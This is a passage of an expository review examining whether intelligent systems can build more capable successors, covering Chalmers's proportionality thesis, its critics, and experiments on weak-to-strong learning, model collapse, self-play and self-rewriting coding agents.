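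Some philosophers reject the starting point and hold that our existence is itself evidence for theories on which there are many observers like us. If intelligence evolves easily on most planets with life, there should be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers as if it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. On this view, our existence would therefore favor easy evolution strongly enough to outweigh almost any evidence that we were lucky. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observations. Without this view, they find the evidence mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument, and they conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the argument.

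In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers still took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He now relied mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine people will eventually be able to simulate. That argument works even if intelligence evolved by luck, because the brain already exists and engineers only have to copy it.

### Methods that can be improved

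A copy of a human brain isn't more intelligent than the original. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", meaning a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. If people make AI by an extendible method, then by definition they will soon be able to make more intelligent systems. This step of the argument therefore depends on whether the method they use is extendible.

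Chalmers warns that biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible. Parents who have children in the usual way can't adjust the process to get a more intelligent child. Genetic engineering might change this, and breeders can extend reproduction to some degree by selecting parents.

Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making a simulation of Einstein more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks simulations could still help people find an extendible method, because researchers could run them faster, run many together, or experiment on them in ways they can't experiment on people.

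He thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, because people have nearly always been able to improve a program or run a learning process for longer. This is a good reason to expect some improvement. A critic who denies that it would take machines past people would have to say that people are already near a limit on intelligence, or that their ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at their own level, and either would be a strange coincidence. Constraints such as difficult births and the need for more food seem to have stopped human brains from growing, but they aren't limits on intelligence in general, and childbirth doesn't limit the size of a computer.

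The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to reach AI+, and that more intelligent systems could then find new methods. His reply is enough to show that a successor could exceed its maker once, but he needs a different premise to get from there to superintelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

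This premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, it can then design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10 per cent per generation, the thesis needs to hold for only 49 generations to give a hundredfold increase.

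He considers the possibility that the gains shrink instead, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. Multiplying 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and continuing in the same way gives a total that never goes much above 1.21. The table compares this with a steady 10 per cent, and with gains that shrink more slowly:

| Generations | Each gain half the last | Each gain nine-tenths of the last | Steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
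| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.88 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 2.35 | 6.73 |
| Limit | 1.21 | 2.65 | None |

The first generation is the same in all three cases, so one successor that exceeds its maker is no evidence about where the line will end. Even after two generations, only a very accurate test could distinguish steady gains from gains that shrink by a tenth each time. Shrinking gains don't always lead to a limit. If the gains were 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10 per cent, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a tenfold increase would take about six billion generations.

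All these figures depend on a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could hold on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He requires only that the scale fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. This requirement is reasonable but makes the thesis hard to test.

He offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs and an even larger gain in the next generation. He says that even among people, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important.

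The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes this example on two grounds. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns continue over many generations. Second, skill at design is different from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. Both criticisms are right. The example makes a large gain at one step more plausible but is almost no evidence for a long series of such gains.

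Chalmers has a better answer to people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. The argument works for any ability that helps make systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. If programs kept getting better at writing programs, their other abilities would improve too, as long as those abilities depended on programming or programmers could build them in. Otherwise, the programs would become extraordinary programmers but no better at anything else, and intelligence in the sense used here would hardly have increased.

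Minds may not create more intelligent successors even if they are able to, so their failure to do so wouldn't refute the thesis. A war or an energy shortage could end the process, or machines might decide that creating successors isn't in their interest. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end first. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

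### What hominid brains suggest about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks to human evolution for evidence about the size of the gains. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction levelled off when k was below 1, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. He uses the reactor as an analogy to ask whether improvements in intelligence lead to enough further improvement to keep the process going.

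His evidence is that each improvement doesn't seem to have been much harder for evolution to produce than the last. About 3.2 million years separate his examples of *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so the advance can't have required a hundredfold increase in size.

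He then argues from the brain's energy use. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking were of little use, evolution would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy it used for most of hominid evolution. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper, because they choose to light more rooms.

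However, selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, so the shorter interval could contain more selection than the longer one. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it leaves limited room for shrinking returns. A new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. If the advantages had become tiny, mutations would have spread so rarely and slowly that evolution would have almost stopped.

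This is a good argument against the view that every small gain in intelligence must take vastly more effort than the last. But a mutation that only slightly improves thinking can bring a large reproductive advantage if success depends on being slightly cleverer than one's rivals, a possibility Yudkowsky himself mentions. Brain growth also stopped during human evolution.

A more basic difficulty is that an intelligence explosion depends on both how hard the next improvement is and how much better the latest mind is at finding it, and hominid evolution is evidence only about the first. No hominid used its greater intelligence to design a cleverer child. Yudkowsky thinks this is a reason to expect more from AI, because a machine could use its discoveries to improve its own programs and hardware. AI could have this advantage, but we can't learn from hominid evolution how large it would be.

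He also argues that improvements should be no harder for engineers to find than for natural selection, apart from evolution's long head start. Engineers can imagine a complete design and work towards it, while evolution needs every intermediate form to be useful, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. This supports Chalmers's premise that people should be faster than evolution, at least once they know which designs are worth trying.

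### What culture suggests

In cultural evolution, minds make the improvements themselves. A group can produce methods that no member could have invented alone, and later members can use these methods to find better ones. So culture is better evidence than hominid evolution that minds can create something more capable than themselves. But nobody in this process has been able to redesign a brain, and critics and defenders of the argument draw opposite conclusions from that.

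In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body would not develop human abilities, and a person who grew up without other people would not become a scientist. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions. On this view, a better brain alone would achieve little, because its environment would limit it.

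Chollet also points out that civilization already improves itself. People use each generation of tools to make the next, and no explosion has followed. In his view, science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists and their funding have grown exponentially, because each advance is harder than the last. He accepts that civilization as a whole may produce superhuman AI, but denies that any individual mind, human or artificial, can design one more intelligent than itself. He also denies that civilization's self-improvement will lead to accelerating growth.

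Intelligence depends on brains as well as surroundings. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes from infancy, and none learned to hold a conversation. Chalmers answered a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen by saying that engineers could give an AI a body and a culture if it needed them. An AI could also start with much of existing human culture, since people have written so much of it down.

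Yudkowsky replies to the point about civilization that people could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Farming, science and computers all improved what people could do with the same kind of brain. Because of this difference, the history of civilization can't rule out an intelligence explosion. But the difference doesn't show that one would occur, and Chollet could fairly answer that some obstacles to science, such as slow experiments, have nothing to do with scientists' brains.

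The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He observes that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a genius. They also can't make animals more intelligent. He thinks recursive improvement happens in civilizations, where many people build on each other's work, and not in any single mind.

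The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quotes the argument about IQ on The Intrinsic Perspective but doesn't accept it, although he shares Chiang's scepticism about superintelligence. The argument has a serious weakness, because raising an adult's IQ means changing a fully formed brain that nobody designed and few people can safely alter, whereas the maker of a new program can change any part of it and try again. Samuel could not have made a chimpanzee good at checkers, but his program learned to beat him. Schooling also raises people's test scores, though not indefinitely.

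Chiang's point about civilizations is more persuasive. If progress needs many minds with different knowledge, one machine working alone may soon get stuck. But AI need not be a single machine. Chalmers imagines a system that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a system would have the abilities of a community even if none of its parts was cleverer than a human genius. Chiang's argument therefore counts against repeated improvement by a lone mind but doesn't rule it out for a society of minds.

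A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel to Good's argument. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the pupils' brains would make the gains shrink. The comparison doesn't refute Good, because the makers of an AI, unlike teachers, can enlarge or rebuild the mind they are trying to improve. But it does show that an argument of this form doesn't prove its conclusion by itself.

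Hanson, by contrast, thought culture was so powerful that Chalmers's conclusion was hardly worth stating. He argued that test scores had been rising by three points a decade and civilization was advancing too, so these processes would eventually produce superintelligence on their own. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not far beyond it. The rise has already stopped or reversed in several countries, so even 90 points now looks optimistic.

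### Trade-offs, harder ideas and bottlenecks

Hoel bases his own objection on evolution. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, since it would have to resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a mind adapted to one set of problems likewise becomes worse at others. If so, there will always be many specialised minds and never one that is best at everything.

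A reader of Hoel's essay replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so trade-offs don't prevent large general differences. A mind doesn't have to be the best at everything to be more intelligent than people. Hoel later added that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He is therefore objecting to a superintelligence with no weaknesses, and he gives no particular reason why successors would stop close to the human level.

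Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He thinks such an extraordinary prediction needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the research needed to maintain that pace rose eighteenfold.

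Progress doesn't necessarily slow when ideas become harder to find, though, if the researchers improve too. The research effort needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the last. If researchers had also become 14 per cent more productive with every doubling, companies would have needed no extra people. Chip designers didn't improve that much, so companies had to keep hiring. In a line of AI systems, each system may also do research that helps to develop the next.

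Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability also doubles the research it can do in a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one, the time per doubling falls from 12 months to 9, then to about 7. If each takes three times as much, the time rises from 12 months to 18, then to 27. Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, but that alone doesn't determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

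Bottlenecks are a stronger reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. An AI might design a new chip in an afternoon, but building the factory to make it could still take years. Such delays limit how quickly one generation can follow another but not how much more intelligent each generation is, so they count more against an explosion within days or months than against steady gains over decades.

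Thorstad and Chalmers agree that physical limits will eventually stop all growth. Thorstad compares intelligence with world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion, which is still nearly seven times the population of 1900. If successive generations of minds levelled off after a sevenfold increase in intelligence, they would fall short of the explosion some people predict but would still be far more intelligent than their original makers.

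Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has raised ratings by a roughly constant amount per year. But the rating scale is logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure the ability to design a better program, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

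In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that if AI systems fully automated AI research, each software improvement might add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. They also discuss whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold the research back, which is the sort of bottleneck Thorstad has in mind.

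## Experiments with successive generations of artificial learners

Researchers can test parts of this argument on computers by giving two programs the same amount of practice, controlling what one passes to the other, and measuring ability after every generation. Most experiments use games or problems with known answers, so they are better evidence about particular skills than about general intelligence.

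### Learning chess from weak players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program that only imitates people can do better than the best of them. It trained language models on chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves, written as text, and the results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500.

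Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached ratings of around 1,500, well above those of any player whose games they had learned from. The third did no better than the players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts the players it learned from would. Near 0, it almost always picks the likeliest move. Suppose 40 of 100 players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always near 0, because that move is the most common choice.

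Zhang and colleagues proved that if every expert contributes equally to the training data, a model that chooses each move exactly as often as the experts do can't beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. Choosing the most popular move instead amounts to a majority vote, which can do better than any single voter. Lowering a model's temperature makes it favor the most popular moves. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, this raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

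A vote helps only when people make different mistakes. If all sixty players made the same mistake, the model would make it too. The moves in the third model's training games varied less than those in the other two sets, which may be why that model didn't improve.

The new ability came from combining what many players knew. The researchers warn that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The improvement would also be hard to repeat. The first model's low-temperature games would contain nearly the same move each time a position came up, so a second model trained on them would have few separate mistakes to average out.

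### Strong students with weak teachers

The chess models learned only from the games. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied students that had already learned more than their teachers. They trained a small language model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

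They measured how much of the difference between the small model and the well-taught large one the student made up:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (well-taught student − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, its student 70 and the well-taught student 80, the share recovered is one half. A student that merely equals its teacher recovers nothing. The results varied a great deal from task to task:

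| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and above 40% for some students only slightly larger than their teachers |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10% |

The students could beat their teachers because they had already learned from a huge amount of text, and the teachers' answers mainly brought out abilities they already had. Too much training made some students worse, since they began to learn the teacher's mistakes too. On the language questions, the researchers got better results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from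 about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

Later theoretical work reached similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which the student is guaranteed to beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The main limits it identifies are a poor teacher and too much training on the teacher's answers.

These results support Turing's idea that a weaker judge can guide a stronger mind. But people, not the small model, designed the large model and wrote the text it learned from. Much of that text came from people who could do the tasks well. Burns and colleagues point out that abilities no person has displayed may be harder to bring out.

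"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) also tested a chain of models, each larger than the last and each teaching the next. With two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, the final student solved more chess puzzles than it did when the smallest taught it directly. The same method helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences. Even in chess, the extra ability at each step depended on someone having already trained a larger model.

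### When each generation copies the last

If a successor is no larger than its predecessor and learns only from the predecessor's output, it has no obvious source of improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show this with a standard formula. Let Q be the probabilities with which the old model produces each possible text, and R those of its successor. Training usually tries to minimise

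H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) is a penalty for differing from the old model. It is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor by this standard is an exact copy.

Real successors learn from a limited sample, so they copy imperfectly and the errors build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) reports that in their experiments rare material disappeared first and the output drifted towards a degenerate version of the original. In one of their examples, each generation of the model continued a passage about medieval architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

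The simplest case is a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the new distribution, fit another, and so on. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average

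new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance therefore falls by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original.

A few chains with unusually high variance raise this average. In a typical chain, the variance falls by about 2 per cent a generation, to roughly 13 per cent of its original value after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias in the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical chain still loses about 1 per cent a generation because random changes compound, and a 10 per cent rise doesn't make up for a 10 per cent fall.

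Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the spread of a normal distribution disappears after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. They also find that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. Suppose each generation learns from 1,000 randomly drawn words. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the text has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample, while a word ten times as common has a chance of about 4 in 100,000. If each model learns its vocabulary only from its sample, a missing word can never return.

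Learners in the chains of human learners that Griffiths and Kalish modeled drifted back towards what they already expected. A model that is only refitted to the most recent sample has no such expectations, so where it ends up depends on chance differences.

### Keeping old data and checking new data

One remedy for model collapse is to train each generation on the original data and the output of all earlier generations, instead of only the newest output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) is the best-known paper on this method.

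A simple calculation shows why it helps. Suppose each generation has only to estimate an average, from batches of equal size and spread. Call the variance of the first estimate's error 1. If every generation uses only the latest batch, each step adds another 1, so the hundredth estimate has an error variance of 100. If generation *t* uses all the batches so far, the newest is only 1/*t* of the data and adds only 1/*t*². The total is

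1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. The error stays small, but the hundredth estimate is still slightly worse than the first. Keeping old data prevents a decline without producing an improvement.

Researchers disagree about how reliably mixing in real data prevents model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models learn only from generated data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models collapsed even when some of their training data was real, and an argument that keeping all the data only delays collapse.

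Some of this disagreement comes from studying different procedures. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that moves a fraction of the way back towards the real distribution in each generation. The fraction can shrink towards zero and still remove the original error if it doesn't shrink too fast. If it is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error eventually vanishes. If it is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. The share of real data in any one generation is therefore a poor predictor of the long-run error.

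The other remedy is to check the generated data and discard what fails. Unlike storage, this can raise performance, because the checker adds information about which outputs are good. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), models trained on the examples that pass can do much better than models trained on unchecked ones, and sometimes better than models trained on the full set of human examples.

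As with the tests of chess programs, systematic faults in the checker limit the possible gains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) distinguishes early improvement from the point where the process settles.

### Self-play

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program can use them to check how well it played. The company DeepMind used this in AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

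AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Before each move, the program used these suggestions to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Samuel's checkers program had also learned by looking ahead, but it could use only features he had listed.

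*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero beat both games' earlier champion programs, which relied on rules of thumb written for each game. But its abilities remained narrow. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, so the program had to learn each game separately.

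The clearest case of repeated improvement in a created successor is a game-playing network in which each version learned from games played by earlier versions. The first version moved at random, and later ones played better than any person. The new information came from the rules, the results of the games and an enormous amount of calculation. Progress was fastest at first and then slowed. People designed the learning method, which did not change as the network improved.

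Since then, researchers have tried the same with language models. Ordinary language has no winning position, so one copy of the model, the proposer, invents problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. The proposer's reward is highest for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which start from an existing model but use no further human examples.

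Absolute Zero sets programming problems and runs the code to check the answers. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, with no outside check. Suppose the solver makes nine independent attempts at a question with two possible answers. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 40 per cent, that falls to about 27 per cent. Training on the majority's answers therefore reinforces whichever answer the solver already tends to give, right or wrong.

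These systems usually improve quickly and then stop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that many become unstable after a few rounds because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that in experiments with R-Zero, new problems stopped differing in useful ways early in training, around when the solver's progress levelled off. Standard measures of variety in wording didn't reveal this.

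The researchers suspect the cause is a difference between games and language. A stronger Go opponent creates new difficulties by playing well, whereas a proposer can reword the same kind of problem. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from such problems, more training only teaches it to repeat itself.

Results are much better when a program can check the answers. The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that self-play works remarkably well for tasks such as formal proofs and executable programs. It also cites a study in which collapse was the normal outcome whenever poor examples got into the training data or rewards were no longer tied to correct answers.

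### Learning from the previous generation

In self-play, one program usually keeps training. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Cook, Lu and colleagues instead started each generation from scratch and let it watch the previous one, a method modelled on cumulative culture. They also compared a whole line of learners with a single learner that got as much total experience, a comparison that many human experiments lack.

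The experiments used three tasks, in which learners had to work out a long sequence of digits, visit coloured goals on a grid in the right order while seeing only a few squares, or find a short route through cities whose positions were at least partly hidden. Learners received no reward for copying. Each could watch a member of the previous generation at work, but less and less often over time, and had to decide for itself how much to imitate.

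The researchers built two versions:

- In the in-context version, the learner's network stays fixed and only its short-term memory changes. A generation lasts for several attempts at one new puzzle, and what passes on is knowledge of that puzzle.
- In the in-weights version, each generation begins with a random network and goes through a whole training run. What passes on is closer to a skill.

In both versions, lines of learners generally did better than a single learner with the same total experience. On the digit task, the in-weights learners needed only one handover to beat a single learner that had trained for as long as five generations. The single learner had settled too early on what it first learned. Resetting part of its network helped, and combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. Newcomers benefited from their lack of habits, as they did among Dalmaijer's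 simulated pigeons.

Before the in-context learners met each other, they practised with a demonstrator that knew the answers but made deliberate mistakes. On the digit task, learners that had practised with a very accurate demonstrator improved less over the generations, because they relied on copying and explored too little. Learners whose demonstrator was too unreliable never learned to make use of others. When the demonstrator made a suitable number of mistakes, later generations surpassed it.

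The new information came from each learner's own exploration and the rewards it received. But the learners didn't have to work out which predecessor to learn from, because the researchers chose the best performer of each generation for the next to watch. In the in-weights version of the route task, two generations were enough to beat a single learner with five generations' experience, but later generations added little.

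### Programs that rewrite themselves

None of these learners could change the way it learned. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested changes instead of requiring proof that they were improvements.

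The system begins with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent examines its own failures on a test, suggests a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code, creating a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then chooses another parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but never excluding the others.

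The researchers ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real Python projects, and separately on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. They then tried the best agents with other language models and on the other test:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
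| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last row is the best evidence that the agents had become better at programming in general, because the agent in that row had never tried Polyglot during its development. On the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used to compare agents, the apparent gain was larger, from 14 to 38 per cent. The gain on the full set was nearly a third smaller, probably because choosing the best of many agents on a short test partly selects for luck.

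Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have also been better at improving agents. Progress was also worse without the archive. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the current best would have discarded both.

The language model inside the agents never changed, but the agents gained better editing tools and better procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing among them. Like the wheel-builders in Lille, later agents inherited improved methods but had the same native ability as the first. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

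Part of the procedure for deciding what to change was also fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. In the earlier system, an agent that got better at coding also got better at changing its own code, but getting better at a task like reviewing research papers wouldn't have the same effect. The new agents could improve their skill at a task and their ability to change themselves separately. Without being told to, they added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

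The researchers then took agents developed on paper reviewing and robotics and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They were significantly better at producing such agents than the original agent was, and nearly all of the advantage came from the improved procedure for making changes. This is a small, direct test of the idea behind Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that better systems are also better at making systems. The result supports that idea but does not show that the gains stay proportionate. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established unlimited or accelerating improvement, since the language model and the tests stayed fixed.

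The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parent agents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, because a high-scoring agent doesn't always make a good parent (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). An agent that is mediocre at the task itself can therefore be chosen if its descendants perform well.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses variation and selection to improve programs that solve a particular problem. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an automatic evaluator scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The method has produced new mathematical constructions and, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), better computer-chip designs and data-centre schedules. It doesn't depend on one company's system, since *CodeEvolve* (2025),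 an open version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 tests.

AlphaEvolve can find solutions that its users could not, but the users normally supply the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their problem statements and scoring rules because they discovered what they wanted only after seeing early results. The new information came partly from running the programs and partly from the experts' refinements.

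*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current systems consistently stop improving and make only superficial changes to themselves because they can't reliably judge whether a deeper change would help. This fits the experiments in which a model grades its own answers. It is less convincing for systems with an outside test, because 80 rounds may be too few to show where the gains end.

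### When the test must improve too

Zenil and colleagues think the source of the test matters most. A system can run without people and still learn from instruments, experiments or a program that checks proofs. They warn of a loop in which related models produce the examples, set the goals and judge the results. The models can then agree more and more without becoming more accurate.

Their title says that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". They define symbolic model synthesis as building and testing explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms, and they include neural networks that do this, so they are not arguing against neural networks as the title might suggest. By their definition, a system like AlphaEvolve already does at least some symbolic model synthesis. Their argument rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, but it does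 not apply to most of the successful methods described here.

Relying on a fixed test is a bigger problem for predictions that all kinds of ability will grow. The rules of Go can stay the same however strong the players become, but a machine that investigates an unfamiliar disease has to decide what to measure, which experiments would separate one explanation from another, and whether an odd result is a discovery or the product of a faulty instrument. Its successors would need to make those decisions better, and no experiment has yet run for many generations with a test that had to improve along with the learners.

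## Present AI systems compared with their makers

Commercial AI systems are far more capable than the programs in these experiments, but harder to draw conclusions from. Nobody controls what passes from one model to the next, and companies keep many of their measurements secret. It is easier to find out whether a model can do things its makers can't than whether it helps them make a better model.

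### Problems the makers had not solved

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good external test, because nobody at the company that built the model knows the answer. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez reports that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, and that Mythos, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Security flaws are easy to check, because an attack that uses one either works or doesn't. Some of the world's best engineers had missed these flaws, so Mythos did better than many people besides its makers.

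Models do worse when there is no answer to check against. The makers of AI do research for a living, and Rodriguez notes that Claude, the model family that includes Mythos, isn't yet doing major research on its own. Researchers say they see early signs of such research in several parts of the training process.

Most tests of AI use self-contained tasks with a clear goal, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. They leave out the difficult part of a real job, where people often have to work out what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

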